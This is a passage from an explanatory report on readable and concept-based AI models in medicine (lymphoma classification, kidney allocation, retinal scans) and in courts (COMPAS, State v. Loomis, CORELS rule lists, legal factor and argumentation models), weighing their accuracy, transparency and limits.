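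Other tests on outside data had mixed results. The eye-scan system failed on a new scanner until people labelled new images, even though its bottleneck consisted of medically meaningful tissues. The concepts in SkinCon gave only a small advantage on outside photographs. Medical concepts therefore seem to help most with the second step, predicting the diagnosis from the concepts. The concept detector still has to read the new hospital's images, and it can fail at this like any other neural network.

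### Lymphoma from blood samples

*Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Hoffmann et al., 2026) presents FlowXAI, which classifies blood samples by the proteins on the surface of their cells. A flow cytometer measures these proteins on tens of thousands of cells per sample. FlowXAI learns rules that use thresholds on these measurements to pick out groups of cells, such as those high in one protein and low in another. It then combines the votes of small sets of these rules to decide whether the patient has lymphoma and, if so, which kind.

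FlowXAI is not a concept-based model in the CBM sense, because the laboratory measures the proteins directly and no network has to translate raw data into concepts. Its closest equivalent to a concept is a group of cells that an algorithm found and nobody labelled, much like the "instalment" node in CAM. A haematologist can still check a rule more easily than a loan officer can check "instalment", because the explanation shows the actual cells on the kind of plot that haematologists use every day.

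Before training, the system sets aside unusual samples. It divides the plot for each pair of the 11 proteins into nine tiles (495 in total), counts the cells in each tile, and measures how far the counts differ from those of a typical sample. Experts inspected 100 of the flagged samples and found that 96 had technical or biological irregularities that would hamper a diagnosis. But the method can't distinguish a spoiled sample from a rare form of the disease, so leaving flagged samples out of training could make the rules worse at recognising unusual patients.

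FlowXAI also rates each of its answers as "confident" if the committee is unanimous, "probable" if at least 80% agree, and "challenging" otherwise. The table shows how well it identified the type of lymphoma in samples from a Munich laboratory, which supplied 19,493 in total. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100% for perfect answers and 0% for answers no better than chance.

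| Training samples | Confident | Probable | Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,594 | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 512 | 87% | 62% | 23% |

With the large training set, FlowXAI scored 81.8% across all test cases. A published neural network trained on 18,274 samples scored 83%, so using readable rules lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on this task.

Thrun and colleagues overstate how little training data FlowXAI needs to match deep learning. They write that it needs approximately two orders of magnitude fewer samples, but 512 is about a thirty-sixth of 18,274, not a hundredth. With 512 samples, FlowXAI beat the neural network's 83% only on the 49% of test cases where its answers were confident, and it did much worse on the rest. The neural network would presumably also score higher if it were scored only on the half of the cases where it was most confident.

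The self-rating is still useful. In the main experiment, 94.3% of the answers rated confident were correct, compared with 79.5% of those rated challenging, so a laboratory could send the challenging samples to its most experienced staff. The model can also learn from 32 samples per type of lymphoma, which would help with rare types, since no hospital has thousands of cases of them.

The researchers also tested FlowXAI on 638 samples from Marburg. The laboratory there measures a different set of proteins, so the Munich rules could not apply and they trained new ones on 200 Marburg samples at a time. When FlowXAI only had to decide whether a typical sample showed lymphoma, it was right for 99% of its confident answers, 89% of the probable ones and 69% of the challenging ones, or about 92% overall. This shows that the method works in a second laboratory, but a hospital buying the system would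 want to know whether a finished set of rules would keep working in a new laboratory, which this test didn't show.

### Which donor kidneys should skip the queue?

Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisation in charge offers each kidney to the people on the waiting list in order, and the kidney deteriorates while one surgeon after another turns it down. The organisation can offer it out of sequence to someone likely to accept, but that is unfair to everyone passed over.

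Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system that recommends when to do this. It predicts the probability p that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a kidney in sequence risks wasting it, at an expected cost of 1 − p. Sending it out of sequence risks unfairness, at an expected cost of βp, where β sets how much unfairness counts. The two costs are equal at

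p = 1 / (1 + β).

With β = 0.5, which makes a wasted kidney twice as bad as an unfair allocation, the threshold is two thirds.

Two readable models estimate p, one a decision tree and the other a list of 80 rules extracted from a random forest. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for p. For example, one rule in the tree covers kidneys with a very poor score on the standard quality index, scarring in more than 20% of their filtering units, and damaged blood vessels. Its interval is 3% to 7%, so the tree recommends going out of sequence. If an interval includes the threshold, the model abstains. The system follows the models if they agree or if only one makes a recommendation, and otherwise defers to a person. In the tests, XGBoost, a black box model, replaced the person.

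The table gives results for 21,574 kidneys that were not used to train the models. An answer counts as correct if it is "in sequence" for a kidney that someone accepted within 100 offers, or "out of sequence" for any other kidney.

| Kidneys | Share | Readable rules right | XGBoost right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree decides | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
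| Only the rule list decides | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | | 70.4% |

Overall, the system was right for 80.2% of the kidneys and XGBoost for 81.5%. Readable rules decided 93.5% of the cases, and using them reduced accuracy by almost nothing where both models agreed.

The system may be deferring the wrong cases, though. XGBoost did better on the deferred kidneys than on those that only one readable model decided. The low accuracy on the latter group is partly intended, because the two-thirds threshold sends a kidney out of sequence even when it has a 60% chance of early acceptance. But on Pollack and colleagues' cost measure, the rules did 20% to 28% worse than XGBoost on that group. Judging from the figures, if the system deferred those kidneys too, its overall accuracy would be about 81.2%, nearly the same as XGBoost's, and the rules would still decide almost four cases in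 five.

Like FlowXAI, this model is a set of readable rules over measurements, such as the donor's creatinine level (a sign of kidney function), rather than a CBM. The rules are still worth reading. One applies only to kidneys recovered "through 2019", so it can never apply to a new kidney. Another uses a donor height below 65 centimetres, probably to identify very young donors.

To show how such a review might work, the researchers had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare 113 rules with medical studies. The agent recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors and reversing 8. One of the eight rules sends a kidney out of sequence if its quality index is good but the donor's creatinine was very high. The agent recommended reversing this rule because recent studies found that patients who receive such kidneys can do well.

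The model predicts whether surgeons will accept a kidney, but this objection is about whether the kidney will work. If surgeons wrongly refuse good kidneys with high creatinine, offering those kidneys in the usual order will waste more of them until surgeons change their minds. The studies are a reason to inform surgeons, or to look quickly for one who will accept. A doctor reading the audit would need to notice this difference, so a doctor should also check any automated review of readable rules.

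The possible benefit is also uncertain. Among discarded kidneys that were not of the poorest quality, the system would have flagged 70.1% (1,920 of 2,738) for faster placement, but nobody knows how many of these surgeons would then have accepted. The error rates also imply that it would have sent about 2,400 kidneys out of sequence that were in fact accepted early, each time skipping patients higher on the list.

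### What makes medical concepts difficult

The eight experts in the eye study all agreed on only 63.5% of the patients, even though they had the same scans, photographs and notes. Some regions of a scan are ambiguous. De Fauw and colleagues trained five copies of the first network, which produce the same map where the image is clear and different maps where it isn't. Clinicians can view all five maps. Where the maps differ, they at least show which part of the retina is in doubt, whereas a single score of 0.5 for "fluid" could mean that the scan is unreadable or that the detector is poor.

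Medical records often leave concepts out. Yang and colleagues' X-ray detectors learned from radiologists' reports, but a radiologist looking for pneumonia may not mention an old rib fracture. If a program labels unmentioned findings as absent, the detector learns to miss the findings that radiologists leave out. The kidney rules use gaps in the records as evidence, with conditions such as "continued smoking not recorded" and "no kidney biopsy". If hospitals kept fuller records, such a rule could give a different result for a kidney in the same condition.

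A concept can also be medically relevant without being visible in the image. Two medical students rated samples of the questions in Yang and colleagues' study from 1 to 4. The X-ray questions from PubMed scored 3.70 for relevance but only 2.77 for whether someone could verify the answer from the image. A detector for a finding that isn't visible in the image can only learn from other features that tend to accompany the finding.

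Some features useful for diagnosis have no name. De Fauw and colleagues expect their tissue map to leave out necessary information in some other areas of medicine, where diagnosis depends on fine texture or degrees of inflammation. They suggest adding channels to the map for such features. That might restore accuracy, but a doctor could no longer check the whole map by eye.

Disease classifications also change. The World Health Organization dropped B prolymphocytic leukaemia as a separate disease in 2022, but the Munich data still use the older labels. When Thrun and colleagues grouped samples by their measurements alone, some official types of lymphoma formed clear clusters but others overlapped. No set of rules, readable or not, can separate types by a difference that the blood test doesn't measure. For most types, doctors need a tissue biopsy to be certain.

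### From stored records to patients

The Moorfields-DeepMind eye-scan system has come closest to being tested in ordinary care. *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, the protocol for a British trial called HERMES, describes how high-street optometrists will send in scans of patients with suspected retinal disease. The system will process new scans every week and give a diagnosis, a referral decision and the urgency. Specialists at a reading centre will provide the correct answers for comparison.

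Testing the AI on patients as they arrive in practice is much better than testing it on stored scans, because the researchers can't select the patients afterwards. But the random assignment in HERMES compares the usual way of referring patients with one in which specialists review the scans remotely. The AI is assessed in a linked accuracy study. The trial can therefore show whether the system's recommendations are right, but not whether patients do better when clinicians use them. The Swedish breast-screening trial could begin to measure that benefit for a black box.

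The two systems from 2026 are at an earlier stage. Thrun and colleagues tested FlowXAI only on past samples and say that it needs prospective validation within a normal diagnostic workflow. They intend it to assist and train experts, not to diagnose alone. Pollack and colleagues also used past data, and excluded donors whose kidneys had been allocated out of sequence. They leave open how staff would respond to the recommendations and who should receive a kidney once it leaves the queue. Even if a hospital can read the rules, it may not know whether following them would save any kidneys.

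## What have they achieved in courts and criminal justice?

Courts could use concept-based models to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, or to predict or justify a legal outcome, such as whether an engineer stole a trade secret. Short, readable rules have matched a secret commercial product at predicting reoffending. For legal outcomes, researchers have been building models with a structure like a CBM's since the 1980s, but judges still have to supply much of the judgement.

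### A simple formula that nobody can see

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts, prisons and parole boards use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. Its core version uses 137 questions, including whether the person's parents were ever in jail. As *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains, it gives scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. It has assessed more than a million people since 1998, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

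On paper, COMPAS looks rather like a CBM. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote the formula from its documentation. The tool combines the answers into a few named subscales, then calculates the risk of violent reoffending as

− w₁·age − w₂·age at first arrest + w₃·history of violence + w₄·work and education + w₅·history of noncompliance.

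Anyone who knew COMPAS's weights and subscales could work out what had raised a defendant's score, as the doctor could in the melanoma example. But its developer, Northpointe (now called Equivant), treats them as trade secrets, so the model is a black box to everyone outside the company, even if it is simple enough to understand.

Outsiders have tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula and have reached conflicting conclusions. Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score for each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record. If the published formula were right, these scores would fall in a straight line with age, but the raw score for general reoffending fell by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, 0.032 per year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 per year after that. The news organisation ProPublica had assumed a straight line when it concluded that being Black raised a defendant's score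 even after accounting for criminal history, so its analysis is unreliable if the line bends.

The reconstruction is partly guesswork because Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers about work, education or drug use. They acknowledge that only the company could confirm their conclusions. With a published formula, they could have settled the question about age in minutes.

### State v. Loomis

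Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

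Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose calculation was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016 (opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*). The court reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report, such as how many times he had been arrested (12), and could argue that other information showed the score to be wrong. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

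The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They must also receive a written warning that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

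These are useful limits, but the court's answer on secrecy is weak. Loomis could check that the report listed the right number of arrests, but he could not find out how much that number had added to his score. He said COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court decided that using sex was acceptable because it made predictions more accurate, without establishing which account was true. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

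### Question 19

In 2016 a parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez from prison in New York, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. He had been in prison for 26 years, since he was 16, and had not broken a prison rule for a decade. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes how he traced the score to question 19, where the evaluator judges whether a prisoner seems to have "notable disciplinary issues". His evaluator had wrongly ticked "yes".

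Rodríguez could not look up how much that answer counted, so he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. When another prisoner's answer to that question was changed from "yes" to "no", his score dropped from 8 to 1.

This was a correction, like the doctor's change to the pigment network score in the melanoma example. If the formula had been published, Rodríguez could have done the calculation himself. Instead, he had to rely on other prisoners he had known for years, who were willing to show him their results.

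Although the effect of the mistake was known and a prison official agreed in writing that the answer should change, nobody changed it. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score and left prison that May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). Because the board released him despite the score, it is hard to say how much the score had influenced the earlier refusal. The case is good evidence that secrecy makes errors harder to contest, but a readable model would not have helped him if officials had still ignored his complaint.

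Courts have miscalculated even the Public Safety Assessment, a completely transparent formula with only nine factors, and at least one such mistake led to a lawsuit. Still, fewer inputs leave less room for error. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries, about 9% of nine-entry forms would contain a mistake, whereas most forms as long as the one for COMPAS would contain one.

Washington Monthly reports that the maker of STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence, lets defence teams inspect its code under a court's confidentiality order and claims a 54% share of the American market. Companies argue that nobody would develop such tools without trade secrets, but this example shows that disclosure to the defence need not ruin a business. Some other companies might still be unable to afford it.

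### Three rules against 137 questions

Secrecy might be worth tolerating if it bought better predictions. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested this with an algorithm called CORELS, which finds short lists of if-then rules. They used records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and tried to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. This list is typical of the results:

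1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict "yes".
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict "yes".
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict "yes".
4. Otherwise, predict "no".

Across ten test sets, such lists were right for 66.5% of people on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when a medium or high score counts as "yes". The difference is far smaller than the variation between test sets, so the two performed about equally well.

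CORELS also proves that its list is the best of its kind, judged by its errors plus a penalty of 0.005 for each rule. The algorithm builds lists one rule at a time and discards a list, along with all its possible continuations, once it can show that none of them would beat the best list found so far. If the final list performs poorly, the proof shows that the cause is this type of rule or these inputs, rather than a poor search.

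Judges and defendants can challenge the reasoning of such a list in a way they can't with COMPAS. A lawyer for a 19-year-old man with no record can see that the client gets a "yes" because of his age and sex alone, and can object that a court should treat youth as a reason for leniency. A 40-year-old man can see that his sex doesn't affect his result.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a weighted sum of two features, age and number of previous convictions, predicted recidivism about as accurately as COMPAS. They also found that people with little or no experience of criminal justice could do roughly as well after reading a short description of each defendant.

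Later work complicates that second finding. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found that people again came close to COMPAS on the original task (64% against 65% accuracy) when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback. In predicting arrests for violent crime, which were much rarer, people without feedback were right only 60% of the time, compared with 89% for COMPAS. But always answering "no" would also have scored about 89%, so accuracy is a poor measure there.

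Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people and models to rank offenders by risk. For one set of records, they supplied up to 15 risk factors, including employment and drug use. The half of the offenders whom people considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, which is little better than chance. The figure was 74% for a widely used risk checklist and 80% for a logistic regression. More information improved the regression's ranking, so two features are not always enough. Still, the regression was the best model in this test, and it is a weighted sum that anyone could inspect.

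These results don't show that the predictions are good. In the Broward data, 46% of people faced a new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. CORELS and COMPAS were each right about two-thirds of the time. The results are also little evidence about CBMs, because these rules use features such as age, which a clerk can copy from a file, rather than concepts that a neural network has to detect.

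### What counts as reoffending

A readable rule can still treat groups unequally. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts ProPublica's finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be misclassified as higher risk. The CORELS lists showed a similar gap without using race. Even when Angelino and colleagues allowed race as an input, none of the best lists used it. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6), so rules based on age and prior offences produced more false alarms for them.

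A readable rule shows where the gap comes from, so a county can debate whether prior offences should count so heavily. But the county cannot tell from the rule whether the records of those offences are fair.

All these models learn from arrests, charges or returns to prison, because nobody has a record of every crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 released prisoners, and 40 in each commit another crime. Police catch 30 of the 40 in the first neighbourhood, where they patrol more, and 20 in the second. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group 50% riskier, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. People in the first neighbourhood would also have longer criminal records because of the extra patrols, so the model's inputs and its target would be biased in the same direction, and testing it against the same records could not reveal the bias.

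Washington Monthly describes a related experiment with PredPol, software that forecasts where crime will happen. Outside researchers rebuilt the software from the company's published general description of its method and ran it on simulated crimes spread evenly across a city. It still directed police to areas that were overrepresented in police records, and the additional crimes recorded there appeared to confirm the forecast. The published description allowed researchers to discover this problem, which came from the data.

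### Factors, issues and outcomes

A court has to give reasons, so a judge can't rule against a company merely because companies like it usually lose. Researchers in AI and law therefore developed models based on legal factors, which are typical patterns of facts that favour one side. *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to HYPO, a program for trade-secret disputes. HYPO cited a past case for one side, pointed out for the other side how that case differed from the current one, and then gave the first side a reply. Its successor CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases, grouped factors under the legal issues a court must decide. Issue-Based Prediction (IBP) then used such a structure to predict who would win.

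In a simplified, invented example, a company accuses a former engineer of taking a valve design to a competitor. To win, the company must succeed on all three issues.

| Issue | Factor for the company | Factor for the engineer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the design valuable? | It took two years to develop | None | Company |
| Did the company keep it secret? | It locked up the drawings | It showed the design to a customer | Disputed |
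| Did the engineer break a promise? | The engineer had signed a confidentiality agreement | None | Company |

IBP decides the first and third issues from the factors alone, because the factors on each issue all favor one side. For the second, it searches for past cases with the same mixture of factors. If owners who locked up their drawings but showed the design to a customer have always won on secrecy, IBP predicts that the company will win. If one of them lost, it looks for a difference that could explain the exception, such as a customer who had passed the design on. If it finds none, it makes no prediction.

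This is close to a CBM whose concepts are factors and whose label predictor is a legal rule. If the judge decides that the customer never saw the design, removing that factor settles the second issue in the company's favour. Both lawyers can also see from the explanation that more evidence about the design's value is unlikely to matter, whereas evidence about the customer could decide the case.

### When a past case settles a new one

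Lawyers often argue that if one person won with a weaker case, another should win with a stronger one. The philosopher John Horty turned this into a formal rule. Let W be the factors that favoured the winner of a past case and L those that favoured the loser. In the new case, let W′ and L′ be the factors for the same two sides. The past case settles the new one if

W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L,

which means that the new case has every factor that helped the earlier winner and no additional factor against that side. Suppose a company once won with locked drawings and a confidentiality agreement, despite having shown the design to a customer. A company with the same factors, plus evidence that the engineer copied files at night, should also win. But if competitors could easily have worked out the design by taking a valve apart, the earlier case no longer settles the matter, because that fact gives the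 engineer a new argument.

This rule rarely settles a whole case, because two disputes seldom match closely enough. Van Woerkom and colleagues instead apply it to a hierarchy of factors, so one past case can settle whether the company kept its secret and another whether the engineer broke a promise. They also allow factors with more than two values. Telling 500 outsiders about a design does more damage than telling five, but a yes-or-no factor for disclosure would treat the two the same.

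The same reasoning applies to the risk of reoffending. In their example, a court has judged an unmarried 30-year-old man with a criminal record and no high school diploma to be high risk. If younger people reoffend more, an otherwise identical 20-year-old should be high risk too. This makes decisions consistent, but if the original decision was wrong, it would repeat the mistake for every similar defendant.

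The Dutch national police already use a version of Horty's rule in a system that helps staff identify fraudulent web shops. Researchers have extended the rule to handle missing information, so it can show whether an unknown fact could still change the result. Investigators can then skip checking details that no longer matter. The task is narrower than sentencing, and a person remains involved in the decision.

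### The right to a fair trial

The most developed model of this kind for a court covers Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time by an independent and impartial tribunal. In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) turn the law into a formal model using methods from computational argumentation, build practical tools from it, and evaluate the tools' effectiveness and usability.

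An earlier version used an abstract dialectical framework, a graph in which each statement has an explicit condition for accepting it. This lets the graph express more than simple attack and support between statements. In a simplified example, the model could accept "the hearing was fair" only if it accepts "the tribunal was independent" and "both sides could present their case". A lawyer who disagrees with the result can trace the conditions back to the statement that caused it.

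In *An explainable approach to deducing outcomes in European Court of Human Rights* (2020), the same three researchers compared this approach with machine learning on how accurately each reproduced the Court's decisions and how well each explained them. Such comparisons need care because the two approaches can start from different information. A person may already have done much of the legal work for the rule-based model by entering, for example, that the tribunal was not independent, while a text classifier has only the text. A high score for the rule-based model shows that its rules reflect how the Court decides, but not that software could reach the right answer from the original application.

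Software that reads the cases needs training data in which people have marked the relevant elements. *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes two studies of people doing this to train systems that predict and explain outcomes. As with knee X-rays, experts must spend time on the labels, and small errors in detecting each element add up.

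Legal texts also pose a problem that X-rays don't, since they can mention a factor without establishing it. A judgment may state that the company showed its design to a customer, that the engineer claimed it did, or that the court rejected this claim. All three statements use nearly the same words, but only the first establishes the factor.

A text classifier can avoid this step by predicting the outcome directly, but someone then has to explain the prediction. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) studied methods that pick out the passages supposedly responsible for a prediction about whether the Court would find a violation. As the title indicates, legal experts did not agree with the results. The methods may be at fault, or they may have correctly identified passages that the classifier relied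 on but no lawyer would cite. Either way, an applicant could not use the highlighted text as a legal reason.

Tests on published judgments may also overstate a classifier's accuracy, because the Court writes its summary of the facts when it already knows the outcome and may emphasise the facts that support it. A classifier could learn from this emphasis and do worse on a new application, where each side describes the facts in its own favour. A model with named factors would have the same problem if software extracted its factors from judgments.

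Courts may benefit sooner from simpler tools. *Tackling the Backlog* (Atkinson, Bareham and colleagues) describes one tool that aims to reduce wrongly completed forms and another that supports decisions. Named concepts suit form-checking well because a form's requirements are usually explicit and a missing signature is easy to verify. Like the Sudoku boards, a form passes only if it meets every condition.

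### Accurate without knowing the law

A model can reproduce nearly every outcome in a dataset without having learned the legal rule. Suppose a claimant must meet six conditions to receive a benefit. There are 63 possible combinations of failed conditions. Suppose also that half the claimants in a test set are eligible and the other half are spread evenly over those 63 combinations.

A model that ignores one condition is wrong only when a claimant fails that condition and meets the other five. This is one of the 63 ways to fail, so the model is wrong about 0.8% of claimants and 99.2% accurate. A model that ignores three conditions is still 94.4% accurate. A government office might accept either score, but everyone who failed only ignored conditions would wrongly receive the benefit.

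With real cases, researchers often can't tell whether this has happened, because nobody knows the complete rule that produced the decisions. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues therefore provide formal descriptions of two areas of law and artificial datasets generated from them. Researchers have used these datasets to test whether what a model learns agrees with the legal reasoning. Because the rule is known, they can create test cases that differ in only one condition. The model in the example above, which was 99.2% accurate, would get every claimant wrong in a test of the condition it ignored.

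Developers can use the same method for any legal rule they can write down. If they can write down the whole rule, though, they may not need to learn it from data. The test is most useful when part of the decision follows a clear rule and part requires judgement, since it can at least confirm that the model respects the clear part.

### Are arguments the best explanation for a court?

Prajescu and Confalonieri assess whether explanations based on similar cases, rules, both, or arguments meet the duties in the GDPR and the AI Act. They find similar cases intuitive, but note that readers have to infer the principle behind them. Rules state the principle but can fail when a new case falls outside them. They conclude that arguments suit the law best because people can challenge them, and that explanations based on cases or rules don't meet European requirements because they don't allow this.

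That conclusion goes too far. A defendant can challenge the CORELS list by pointing out an error in the number of prior offences, or by arguing that a 19-year-old deserves an exception. The EU's Court of Justice has also accepted that telling people how different data would have changed a result may be enough. The comparison is conceptual and includes no experiment on whether judges or defendants understand arguments better.

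One of its examples shows how an argument graph can mislead. A driver hits a child who crossed at a red light. The child's side claims the driver was at fault, and the driver replies that the child ran out unpredictably. The child's side answers that the driver had time to stop. The driver claims to have reacted as well as possible, and the child's side claims the driver was distracted. These last two arguments attack each other. Nobody answers a further argument that the driver was speeding, and it defeats the driver's claim that the child was to blame.

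Prajescu and Confalonieri give the case to the child because that side has the largest set of compatible arguments. If courts decided cases this way, a lawyer could win by adding more arguments. Under the theory they use, a set is acceptable, regardless of size, if it defends itself and nothing more can be added to it. This graph has two such sets. In one, the driver was distracted and is at fault. In the other, the driver reacted as well as possible, and neither side's main claim stands. The case therefore stays open until someone decides whether the driver was distracted.

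The graph would still help the court if used correctly. It shows that the judge should hear evidence about the driver's attention, and that further debate about the red light would change nothing, because nobody has answered the point that the child did not understand traffic rules.

### When the parties dispute the concept itself

The most serious objection to using named concepts in law is that the parties often disagree about what the concepts mean. Two radiologists who disagree about a bone spur are still trying to describe the same knee, but whether five years is a "reasonable time" for a trial depends partly on what people think courts owe them. A model's output of "reasonable time: no" can look like an explanation when it only restates the disputed conclusion. More expert labels would not solve this, because a majority vote among lawyers doesn't have the authority of a court ruling.

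Question 19 had this problem because it asked whether someone "appears" to have "notable" disciplinary issues, even though prisons keep an official record of each prisoner's offences against the rules. Rodríguez learned that evaluators had answered "no" for some men who had been violent in the past two years. The named input made an evaluator's opinion look like a fact, and the formula then turned that opinion into a number.

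Supporters can reply that naming a concept at least lets people see where they disagree. Rodríguez could object to the answer because he could read the question. If a neural network had inferred "misconduct" from his whole file, he would have had nothing specific to dispute. Similarly, both lawyers in the trade-secret example can focus on the customer who saw the design.

Some models also make differences in values explicit. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a bank customer who wants a refund for a payment he says he did not authorise. The bank argues that he was careless with his password, and he replies that someone hacked his account. Each argument serves a value, and an attack on an argument fails if the court ranks that argument's value above the attacker's. If the court ranks customer protection above due diligence, the bank's argument fails and the customer wins. If it ranks due diligence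 higher, the bank's argument defeats his claim to a full refund. The facts and concepts are the same in both versions, so a losing party can see that the ranking decided the case and can appeal against it.

This reply is convincing when the model organises a dispute that a judge will decide. It is much weaker when the model produces a score and the person affected has no hearing, because showing someone a disputed concept is of little use if nobody has to consider their objection. A fixed list of factors can also exclude an argument that no earlier court has considered, and some of the most important cases depend on such arguments. A court using such a model would therefore need to let either side add a factor and require the judge to respond to it.
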